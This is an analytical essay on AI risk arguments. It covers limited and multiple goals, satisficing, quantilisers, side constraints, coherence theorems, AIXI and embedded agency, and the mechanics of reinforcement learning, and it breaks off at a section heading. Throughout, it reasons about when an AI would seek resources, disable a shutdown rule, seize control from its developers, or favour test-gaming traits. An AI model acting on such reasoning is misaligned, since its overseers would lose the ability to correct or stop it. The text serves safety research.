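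In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects that pessimists assume an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas his company's researchers find its models psychologically much more complex. Yudkowsky replied, in a post that the blogger Zvi quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, "The number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything." He says people describe a superintelligence with one goal only because it is easier to explain, and that one with a hundred goals would produce the same results.

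### Staples and paperclips

A small calculation can test this reply. A system has 100 units of resource and values both staples and paperclips. A staple takes 1 unit and a paperclip takes 2, and to keep the arithmetic simple, it can make fractions of either. It picks the combination with the highest total value. Here s is the number of staples and p the number of paperclips:

| How the system values them | What it makes | Units used |
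|---|---|---|
| s + p | 100 staples | 100 |
| √s + √p | About 67 staples and 17 paperclips | 100 |
| s + p, but staples beyond ten add nothing | 10 staples and 45 paperclips | 100 |
| s + p, but staples and paperclips beyond ten of each add nothing | 10 staples and 10 paperclips | 30 |
| 0.999 log s + 0.001 log p | 99.9 staples and a twentieth of a paperclip | 100 |

In the first row, the system's objective counts both staples and paperclips, but it makes only staples because they take fewer resources. When the objective uses square roots, each extra staple adds less value than the one before. One more unit of resource adds about 1/(2√s) if used for staples and 1/(4√p) if used for paperclips. The system does best when these are equal, which means making four staples for every paperclip. It makes both but still uses all its resources. Only the system with a limit on both values leaves any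 unused.

Yudkowsky is right that adding a second goal need not make a system seek fewer resources. But "zero relevance" is too strong, because the second goal gets a substantial share in three of the five rows and a small but reliable share in another. The result depends on the shape of each term, meaning how the value of one more item changes as the items accumulate.

His post also mentions that the terms may level off at different rates. If a system values staples by their square root and paperclips by their logarithm, which flattens faster, it spends 18% of a 100-unit budget on paperclips, 2% of a 10,000-unit budget, and 0.2% of a million-unit budget. A system like this could look balanced while it had few resources and become nearly single-minded as it gained more.

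By contrast, the logarithmic terms in the last row of the table divide any budget in proportion to their weights, so the second value gets 0.1% however large the budget is. If that value were human welfare, 0.1% might be plenty, since a thousandth of the sun's output is about two million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. With linear terms and the same weights, the whole budget would go to the first value and people would get nothing.

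Yudkowsky and Soares consider a smaller share in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page accompanying their book. They imagine an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want", but still doubt that people would be happy with the result. The AI might edit people to suit its other preferences, hold them forever to the values of the 2020s, or count nematodes as people. A small share therefore helps only if the AI cares about the right thing, and we can't work out how likely that is from the arithmetic.

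Pinker's engineers might respond by listing more goals, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that the list would have to be prohibitively long. In the paper's model, a designer gives an agent information about human preferences, and the agent maximises a fixed objective based on that information. Under the paper's conditions, an agent that knows its environment well enough causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits about those preferences. Random behaviour is safe in the same model, because reaching a very bad outcome takes skill. The result is a serious problem for designers who have to get everything right in advance, but it applies less clearly to those who can keep correcting the objective, as LeCun proposed.

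A longer list of goals is also more likely to include at least one with no limit. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* A diver fights for oxygen when the tank fails but doesn't stockpile it at home. The same diver may also want to improve the world without end, so the diver's wants as a whole have no limit. In the table, capping only the staples moved the spare resources to paperclips.

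### Why a limited goal may not stop the search

The system that wanted ten of each had 70 units left over, but only because it was certain that it had succeeded. A real system could have miscounted. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is for a particular car to be red. It could still use energy to make extra sure of the colour and to build defences so that nobody could ever paint the car blue.

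Suppose a system's goal is to have ten staples and ten paperclips, and it is 99% sure that it has them. It values success at 1 and failure at 0, and has 70 units of resources. Each unit it uses for checking halves the remaining chance of failure, so one unit raises its confidence to 99.5% and ten raise it to about 99.999%. If the system maximises expected utility and has no other use for the resources, it will use all 70 units, because each one still slightly increases the probability of success.

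*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compares any score with a ceiling to an exam marked out of a hundred, where further study can never earn more than the marks still missing. If the improvements continue forever, the gains must shrink towards zero, though they need not reach it. Even a small penalty for using resources can therefore end the process. Suppose each check uses one unit of resources and the penalty is 0.0001 per unit. The sixth check is worth making because it adds about 0.00016 to the score, but the seventh is not, because it adds only 0.00008. The penalty has to cover everything the system might use, including things that belong to other people.

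A goal can also end at a deadline. If the goal is only that the car is red at noon on Friday, nothing that happens later affects the score. A rule outside the goal could also stop the system. *Why might general intelligences have long term goals* considers an AI that switches off automatically once it is 99.9% likely to take a bite of an apple. According to the paper, the rule would probably work for the apple but not for a goal like fixing climate change, where the AI might become superintelligent long before it reached 99.9% and decide to prevent the shutdown. The arithmetic is the same as for the coffee robot, because a system that values the last 0.1% has a reason to disable a rule that would stop it from gaining that 0.1%.

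A cap does make gambling less attractive. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems whatever they want that is cheap to provide, such as a high score from a grader, as long as they aren't caught undermining their developers. If a system can get at most 1, and is 99% sure that its developers will give it 1, it gains by seizing control only if it is more than 99% sure of succeeding. If control were worth 100 to it, even a 1% chance would be enough. The paper accepts that this protection stops working once an AI can be nearly certain of seizing control.

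Satisfying some of an AI's motives can also leave worse ones to determine its behaviour. The same post gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once the developers have satisfied the easy motives, the ambitious ones determine nearly all of its behaviour, although the AI would still be reluctant to get caught and lose what it has.

Capping a goal works best on systems that can reach the cap honestly. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* imagines a school that pays teachers according to test scores. If the school instead pays a fixed bonus for scores above a threshold, good teachers who expect to reach it have no reason to teach to the test, but bad teachers still do.

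Training can also fail to produce the behaviour that a capped reward favours. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained simulated agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned a second reward for relieving artificial needs, which could never total more than 0.75 in one attempt. On each of 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, at least one way of completing the task earned more than 0.75. Even when the agents had a button that reset their needs directly, the best strategy was to press it once or twice and then finish the task. But only 2 of 80 training runs with the button produced an agent that solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The failed agents hardly learned at all, and their behaviour stayed close to random rather than becoming constant button-pressing. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each press fixed the problem in every run.

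### Settling for enough

If limited goals are dangerous because the system maximises, designers could try to build one that doesn't. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for behaviour organised around an aspiration level, a standard of what is good enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that a satisficer behaves differently once it has reached its target, so satisficing is more than a low-effort approximation to finding the best option.

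A mathematical definition of satisficing can easily lose what distinguishes it from maximising. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) represents the aspiration level as a utility of 1 for any result above a threshold and 0 for the rest. An agent that maximises the expected value of that function maximises its chance of passing the threshold, so if its goal were a fixed number of staples, it would keep recounting them. A true satisficer would accept any plan with, say, a 95% chance of success and have no preference for one with 99.9%.

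An agent that accepts a good enough plan loses the difference in performance between that plan and the best one, which may be small for a tournament timetable and large for a cancer treatment. The level that counts as good enough also has to be realistic. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* finds that when the level is too high, its model agent keeps exploring and never settles on an action.

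A more serious problem is that "good enough" doesn't exclude drastic plans. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a hard-working mind and hand over all the work. Similarly, a satisficing AI's goal would not rule out building a maximiser, or turning itself into one, if that got the job done. Whether it would do so depends on the order in which it considers its options. If it starts with the ordinary ones, it will usually find something acceptable before it gets to designing a new AI.

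Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers could train lasting laziness into a very capable system. They argue in *It’s Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that a rule like "push on reality in this direction" is simpler and more stable than "push a little, but not too much, and don't build anything that pushes harder". This is a prediction, and they have no experiment on highly capable systems to support it. Their commercial argument is easier to accept, since customers pay for agents that persist with difficult tasks.

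Satisficing doesn't remove the tendency to stay switched on either, because Turner and Tadepalli's result doesn't depend on maximising. The agent that picked at random between the two outcomes it valued most was a satisficer, and it stayed on as often as a maximiser. But it could pick Off whenever Off was good enough, while a maximiser picks Off only when it is the best outcome.

One refinement is to give the target a maximum as well as a minimum. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for an expected result within a range, such as between ten and twelve paperclips. An ordinary satisficer corresponds to a range whose maximum is the most it could achieve. A lower maximum rules out a plan expected to produce a million paperclips. But the maximum applies only to what the designers measure, so it wouldn't rule out a plan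 to make eleven paperclips and guard them with an army.

### Choosing at random from the better actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantiliser, which limits how unusual an AI's actions can be. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which might give each action the probability that a human would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q (the best 1% if q = 0.01), keeping their relative probabilities.

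No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. It follows that

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

for any harm that depends on the action, including harms nobody thought to put in the utility function. If a human running the chess club's server would do something disastrous once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does it at most once in 10,000. If the disastrous action had the highest score, a maximiser would do it every time.

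How much performance a quantiliser gives up depends on how often people would take the good actions. If the scores of ordinary human actions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, imitating people averages 0.5, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 averages 0.995, and a maximiser gets 1. But if the only cure for a disease is a treatment that a human researcher would try once in a billion attempts, the same quantiliser tries it at most once in ten million. A quantiliser is much more useful for doing familiar work well than for discovering something that people would hardly ever think of.

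The bound also grows with repetition. Two separate choices with q = 0.01 can make a particular pair of actions 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely as before. A thousand harmless-looking edits to a server could add up to a program that no human would have written. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and finds an efficient way to compute the policy, but it assumes that the costs are independent. That assumption fails when individually harmless steps combine to cause harm.

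*When to use quantilization* argues that the method gives the best guarantee when the utility function may have missed very large harms but no comparably large benefits. If the missed harms are small, the designers might as well maximise. If the missed harms and benefits could both be enormous, which the post describes as realistic for a fully autonomous AI, only plain imitation has any guarantee. Ordinary actions can have huge effects through long chains of events, and a quantiliser might keep the harmful effects while losing the good ones that used to balance them.

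MIRI argues that a quantiliser would be less likely than a satisficer to build a maximiser, because doing so would be very unlikely under the base distribution. That was a reasonable assumption in 2015, but people now commonly hand tasks to powerful AI agents, so a base distribution drawn from current human behaviour would include doing this.

### Side constraints

A side constraint is a rule that excludes an action whatever the action would achieve. A large enough gain can outweigh a penalty, as in the coffee robot example, but not a side constraint. A robot that discards every plan that involves touching the switch, and then picks the best of the rest, leaves the switch alone however much reward it could gain by touching it. Its expected reward is 0.99 instead of 1 when the chance of shutdown is 1%, and 0.95 when the chance is 5%. The rule reduces expected reward by the difference between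 the best plan overall and the best plan it permits.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems built on optimisation cannot respect such rules and will treat them as one more weight to trade against the others. A chess engine is a counterexample, because it never considers an illegal move, however strong the move would be. But programmers can define a legal chess move exactly and write the definition into the search, whereas developers of language models rely largely on training, which may leave the system only strongly reluctant to break a rule. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) treats a single score as a useful approximation in some settings, and argues that open-ended systems also need constraints they cannot trade away. Amodei is hopeful on this point because he thinks training can teach a model how to carry out its tasks, so that it doesn't have to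 work out its methods from the goal alone.

A rule that judges actions gives up an advantage of outcome-based objectives. As Marklund and colleagues point out, a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but to judge each step directly, the designer needs some idea of which steps are acceptable. In their model, however, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still produce something valuable.

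The wording of a rule matters. "Do not tamper with the switch" restricts the robot's own actions, whereas "Make sure that nobody tampers with the switch" is a goal that could give the robot a reason to lock people out of the kitchen. Even with a well-worded rule, the system optimises over everything the rule permits. Zvi expects a capable rule-following AI to conclude that gaining power is good and to pursue it within its restrictions. That seems likely if power would help the system achieve its goals and the rules leave worthwhile ways of gaining it, though a rule against acquiring more access than the task needs would remove some of those ways.

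Uncertainty makes absolute rules harder to apply. Almost any command on a server has a tiny chance of crashing it, so a system forbidden to risk a crash can do almost nothing. If the rule allows a risk of up to one in a million per command, a thousand permitted commands can add up to a risk of about one in a thousand. The designers then have to decide how much total risk the work is worth, which is the trade-off the rule was meant to avoid.

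## Whether a capable agent must have consistent preferences and find the best action

The coffee robot, the staple maker and Tarsney's random agents all choose the option with the highest expected utility, which real systems may not do. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney calls expected utility maximisation "undeniably a substantive assumption". People usually defend it by arguing that an agent with inconsistent preferences will keep losing things it values, so a capable agent will come to have consistent ones. Even with consistent preferences, the agent would need enough time and memory to work out which option is best.

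### What the utility theorem proves

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit expected utility. Their theorem is about lotteries, in which each outcome has a known probability, and it has four axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
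3. Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y still prefers X if there is some chance that it will get a third thing, Z, whichever it picks.
4. Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of X is high enough, and worse than Y when it is low enough.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the lottery the agent prefers. The utilities are worked out from the agent's own choices. For example, the chess club's system might prefer a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. We can set the value of a win at 1 and a loss at 0. If the system is indifferent between a certain draw and a 60% chance of winning (with a loss otherwise), a draw is worth 0.6 to it. It will then refuse a draw when it has a 70% chance of winning and would otherwise lose.

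The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate any of this, and it doesn't show that real agents satisfy the axioms. People often violate independence in the Allais paradox. Many would rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so no utility function fits both answers.

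### How a money pump works

Suppose the chess club's system rents a server from company A. It prefers B to A because B is faster and costs only a little more, and C to B for the same reason. But C costs so much more than A that the system prefers A to C. A dealer charges 1 unit for each switch, so the system pays 3 units to move from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. It then has the server it started with and the same reason to switch again, so ten rounds cost it 30 units.

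In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a newly hired professor loses $60 to a dean in the same way, by trading job offers in a circle. Gustafsson accepts that this version of the argument fails against an agent with foresight. If the chess club's system knows that three offers are coming, it can predict that it would accept the last one and return to A. It therefore pays 1 to move to B and refuses the second offer, because accepting would lead back to A and it prefers B.

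A dealer can also exploit an agent that looks ahead, by making the offers in a different order. He first offers to leave the system with A, and make no more offers, for 1 unit. If it refuses, he offers C for nothing, and if it refuses that, he offers B for nothing. At the last offer, the system would take B rather than keep A. At the second, it would therefore be choosing between C and B, and would take C. The first offer is therefore a choice between C and A minus 1 unit, and the system prefers A minus 1 unit. It pays to keep a server that it could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

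Gustafsson finds money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. For example, an agent violates continuity if it will not accept any risk of crashing the server, however small. It would pay 1 unit to eliminate a 1% risk, and the same to eliminate a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be wasteful, but the agent gets something it wants each time. Because there is no certain loss to avoid, money pumps give a capable agent no reason to abandon an absolute rule.

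### The argument about capable agents

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue about what rationality requires. Writers on AI risk use them to predict what capable systems will be like. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017), Yudkowsky asks why an AI would care about a formalism just because academics like it. His answer is that an agent without consistent utilities defeats itself by its own standards. The full argument runs as follows:

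1. An agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility will accept some series of choices that is certain to leave it worse off.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not do this.
3. Therefore, they will act as if they maximise expected utility.

People who use the argument usually add that such systems will seek resources and resist being shut down. Tarsney is sceptical of the argument, although he assumes its conclusion in his own theorems. Critics have challenged both premises and the step from the conclusion to power-seeking.

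### A utility function for every behaviour

Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk for the research group AI Impacts, describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller is back at the start with less money, but the airline has not exploited the traveller, who wanted to spend time in Paris. Similarly, the system that rents three servers in turn might prefer that sequence.

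In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah disputes the claim that intelligence by itself implies goals. If a utility function can refer to the whole history of the world, then every possible behaviour maximises one, including that of a brick or a robot that only twitches on the floor. We therefore can't predict what a system will do from the fact that it maximises expected utility, unless we also know what sort of thing it cares about. Shah treats the chance that people will deliberately build systems with goals as a separate matter.

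Gustafsson rules this out by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. That suits a theory of rationality, but someone predicting an AI's behaviour can't assume that it will care only about differences a philosopher considers reasonable to care about.

Grace (2021) gives a better reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. An observer may be able to find preferences that fit a sequence of actions, even when the actions conflict with what the agent wants. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. If the program wants the user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change, even though an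 observer could say it might have wanted that exact series of purchases.

Grace identifies three ways this pressure could act: the agent might correct itself, its developers might correct it, or it might lose out to more consistent competitors. She also expects the corrections to make systems more goal-directed on average. A company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different priorities wastes effort reversing its own policies, and would make more progress in almost any direction by sticking to it. A program that seeks money and memberships is much more likely to start buying memberships more shrewdly than to start preferring a particular series of purchases.

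Grace's reply restores a link between consistency and goals, but only a probable one, and only if the system has preferences distinct from its behaviour. She accepts that the argument may not apply to a system that has only tendencies to act in certain ways, though its makers' preferences could still exert a similar pressure.

### Preferences with gaps

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues against the first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention losses. The complete class theorem, which people cite for the premise, does cover policies that do worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. The link between losses and the axioms therefore has to come from money-pump arguments, and Thornley argues that the one for completeness fails.

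An agent that always chooses when given two options can still have incomplete preferences, because it may choose one without preferring either or being indifferent between them. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The album's owner might prefer neither, and still prefer neither if someone added a dollar to the egg. If she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg, just as it would make her prefer one of two pots of $10. Thornley calls a lack of preference that persists in this way a preferential gap. An agent that has one violates completeness, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

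Suppose she has the album and a dollar, and a trader offers her the egg for both. She might accept, since she doesn't prefer them to the egg. He then offers her the album alone for the egg, and she might accept again, which leaves her a dollar poorer. She can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She has turned down the album and the dollar together, so she refuses the album alone and keeps the egg. Thornley proves that this rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

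Gaps in an agent's preferences could matter for safety. Suppose the chess club's system had a gap between shutting down on Friday and continuing to play. The prospect of a few extra wins would give it no reason to delete the shutdown command, just as the extra dollar gave the album's owner no reason to prefer the egg.

However, the rule requires a record of the options already turned down. If two copies of an AI system deal with the same trader on different days and don't share records, the second copy can't take into account what the first turned down. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* also finds completeness quite reasonable, and asks for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system that lacks it. One candidate is a system that does nothing whenever it detects that a situation is unlike its training. It would still do nothing if someone made the alternative slightly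 better or slightly worse.

Training may discourage incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that developers usually collect people's preferences by asking which of two options is better, without letting them answer that the two are incomparable. A system that learned from such data would have little opportunity to learn which options people find incomparable. Thornley has shown that a capable agent could have incomplete preferences without being worse off, but whether AI systems will have such preferences depends on how developers train them.

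### How strong the pressure is

Some organisations with cyclic preferences survive fierce competition. Suppose a company's three directors rank three server providers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each director is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A board that decides by majority vote is therefore open to a money pump. Boards continue to vote, presumably because nobody manages to exploit them or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

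A money pump requires a trader who knows about the cycle and controls the offers. Someone who wanted to cheat the chess club's system would find it easier to send a false invoice, so the system's developers might do better to teach it about fraud than to remove every cycle from its preferences. Removing a cycle would also make some of the system's choices worse by its original preferences. If it switched from preferring A over C to preferring C over A, it would sometimes pay for C when its original preferences favoured A.

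Self-correction can also fail. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines an agent with inconsistent preferences. It prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides they are worth the same as pears. Now it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to oranges and pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences still form a cycle. She suspects failures like this are rarer than improvements, but says she doesn't know.

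Human beings are evidence that the pressure towards consistency can be weak. As Grace notes, people still give inconsistent answers to the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. Developers can change an AI system much faster than evolution changes people, but they will probably correct the inconsistencies that cost money or spoil tasks, and may never notice the others. A purchasing agent that has handled millions of orders could be very consistent about prices and still have no settled preference about its own shutdown.

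### AIXI, an agent with unlimited computing power

A consistent agent still has to find the best action. Hutter, who devised the universal intelligence score with Legg, also defined an ideal agent called AIXI that does this in an unknown world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing an action at step k:

a_k = arg max Σ … max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

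Here a is an action, r is a reward, and m is the final step. "Arg max" means the action with the highest total. The last sum covers every computer program q that would produce a given sequence of observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. AIXI treats each program as a theory of the world and, like the universal intelligence score, gives shorter programs more weight. The combined weight of the programs that produce a particular future measures how likely that future is, and AIXI multiplies it by the rewards in that future. It then works backwards from the final step, averaging over the possible outcomes and picking the best action at each of its turns. As it observes more, it discards the programs that don't fit.

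No computer can carry out this calculation. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no general procedure can identify them all, so there would be no way to confirm that AIXI's last sum was complete.

AIXI considers only computable theories of the world, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so none of its theories can describe a world that contains an agent like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that when two AIXI agents meet, neither has the true description of its surroundings among its theories, because those surroundings include the other agent.

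### Agents inside their world

Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI because it leaves out problems that every real agent has. Their objection is not that nobody could run it, and they compare themselves to a theorist who uses an impractical model to understand practical systems.

"Embedded Agency" contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his mind. Nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material as everything around her. She has no fixed boundary like the screen and the controller, and she is too small to hold an exact model of a world that includes her. She also has to reason about herself, since she might improve her own thinking or damage it.

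The chess club's system is like Emmy, because an engineer can edit its code, another program can fill its memory, and a command on the server can shut it down. AIXI is like Alexei. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that AIXI assumes nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy. An agent that believed this couldn't foresee an engineer changing its goal, so it would have no reason to prevent the change. The usual arguments that an agent would preserve itself and its goals therefore apply only to an agent that knows it is part of the world, and AIXI, the best-known formal model of an ideal optimiser, does not describe such an agent.

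An agent's knowledge of its own program also causes problems. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10 and wants only money. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If the program proves that taking $5 leads to $5 and taking $10 leads to less, the agent takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If the agent found a proof of the sentence "If I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get nothing," it would take the $5. The first half of the sentence would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the sentence would make it true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that whenever a system can prove that a proof of a sentence would make it true, the system can prove the sentence itself. Given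 enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 gives taking it a probability of zero, so calculating what would happen if it took the money means dividing zero by zero. People take the $10 without trouble, but nobody has a complete theory of how an agent that is part of its world should evaluate actions it will not take.

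A small agent may be unable to learn as AIXI does, by ruling out theories until the right ones dominate. If none of the theories it can hold is exactly right, its confidence may swing between wrong ones forever. It also cannot work out everything that follows from its beliefs, just as people know the rules of chess but not who wins with perfect play.

Researchers have repaired some of these faults. Reflective AIXI uses a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult it. When a definite answer would cause a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. Agents with access to it can reason about each other as equals. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, partly because an algorithm that can be stopped at any time can approximate it. But Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power.

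Wyeth and Hutter also studied a simpler repair, in which AIXI predicts its own actions along with everything else. For some sequences of actions, it never reliably learns a world that just repeats its last action. A mathematical adjustment fixes this for worlds without randomness. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose those sequences in practice.

These results show that there is no agreed definition of the best action for an agent like Emmy. The same is true of people, some of whom have conquered countries, so the results don't show that Emmy is harmless.

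### The frame problem

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen draws a much stronger conclusion from the limits of computation, arguing that no agent could maximise a realistic utility function and that instrumental convergence therefore fails too. His reason is the frame problem, which he describes as the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might be relevant in a complex world.

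He illustrates it with chess. If a player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences to consider, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. In the physical world, the options aren't even limited to a fixed set of moves or words. An AI trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, then the ways of dealing with each, and then how those measures interact, since replacing wood with metal, for example, stops termites but allows rust.

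A large number of possible action sequences does not by itself make the best one hard to find. Suppose a driver must cross a grid of 20 by 20 city blocks, always heading north or east. There are about 138 billion routes, but a navigation program can find the fastest without listing them. It works out the quickest way to reach each of the 441 junctions in turn, using the answers for the junctions before it. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for perfect play in chess, but a chess engine only has to find better moves than its opponent, and it does that while examining a tiny fraction of the possible games.

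Heylighen accepts that rules of thumb avoid the explosion and that extra computing power helps with chess, coding and proving theorems, but he objects that most rules of thumb work in only one field. Yet he argues that language models have overcome the problem by learning from human text which next steps are plausible in almost any context. An AI agent built on such a model would have the general guidance that he thinks a planner needs.

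### Planning without computing the best plan

Instrumental convergence doesn't require an agent to find the best plan. A student who has no idea what career she wants may still save money, look after her health and learn mathematics. She has noticed that these help in most of the lives she could lead, without comparing them all. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly describes AI agents as systems that produce a plan that looks adequate given their knowledge and resources.

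An agent has reason to seek general resources because the list of possible obstacles is endless. A factory owner can't foresee whether rust, a flood or a power cut will stop production, so he or she buys insurance and keeps cash in reserve. An agent that could predict everything would need only the tools for its plan, but one that can't has more use for money, spare computers and time, because they help with problems it hasn't thought of.

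Some obstacles are also easy to see. The chess club's system can find a command that will switch it off on Friday without listing every possible disaster. The coffee robot only had to compare 0.99 with 1. Turner and Tadepalli's extension of the power-seeking theorem covers agents that often miss the best action, which also counts against the claim that convergence requires a perfect maximiser.

The frame problem rules out an AI that foresees every obstacle and knows that its plan is the best possible, so forecasts that depend on such an AI deserve little confidence. But an AI wouldn't need either ability for a forecast that it will acquire extra computing power, when it has an easy opportunity, to be correct.

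Heylighen's better argument is that if a language model proposes only steps that seem plausible given human writing, it would never propose making paperclips out of people. He jokingly makes an exception for a model that has read the commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment. But human writing also describes many ordinary ways to gain power, such as hoarding money and hiding mistakes from the boss, and a model can find those plausible too. Further training on results could make it favour whichever of them worked.

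Grace argues that every real agent is at best a "pseudo-agent", because exact utility maximisation is intractable. Pseudo-agents range from an ordinary thermostat to systems much closer to exact maximisation, such as one that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. Humans may not be far along this range, but she thinks they are already enough like maximisers to be alarming.

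She also describes a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, such as moving north when it is in the hall. It would reliably tidy the house, but it would not look for new ways to do so or be under any pressure to become more consistent. Many customers might prefer something closer to this machine than to a maximiser, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. Grace expects the market to settle on systems that do most of what users want without causing them too much trouble. Such systems may still have more agency than is good for society, because buyers have less reason to avoid side effects that fall on other people.

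## Being trained on an objective and having one

Customers may prefer a machine that follows rules to one that maximises an objective, but developers can't directly build in either behaviour. They choose what to reward, and training produces a system that earned high rewards. LeCun claimed in 2019 that AI systems carried out their tasks without regard to the objective they had been trained on. Others expect a trained system to pursue the reward itself, or something that only correlated with the reward during training.

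### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer is training a language model to write programs, and one of the problems is to pair players for a chess tournament. Oakland University's *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner* outlines a common method. The model makes 16 to 64 attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest:

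advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary, is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failed attempt has an advantage of about −0.58.

The algorithm can also work out, for each attempt, which small change to the model's weights would make the model more likely to write the same thing again. It combines these changes:

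change in weights = step size × sum over attempts of (advantage × change that makes the attempt likelier)

Correct attempts therefore become more likely and failed ones less likely. Practical versions add limits on how far one step can move the weights.

The reward enters this procedure only through the advantage. It is never part of the model's input, and no step writes "get a high reward" into the weights. If all 16 attempts are correct, each earns a reward of 1, which equals the average, so the weights don't change.

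A training step also strengthens everything in a successful attempt, including parts that didn't help. Suppose the model remarks on what the tests probably check in 4 of its 16 attempts. Three of those pass, compared with 1 of the other 12. Attempts with the remark have an average advantage of about 1.15, and the others about −0.38, so the remark becomes more common. Over many steps, coincidences tend to cancel out, but a trait that reliably accompanies success keeps becoming more common.

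### Whether reward becomes the goal

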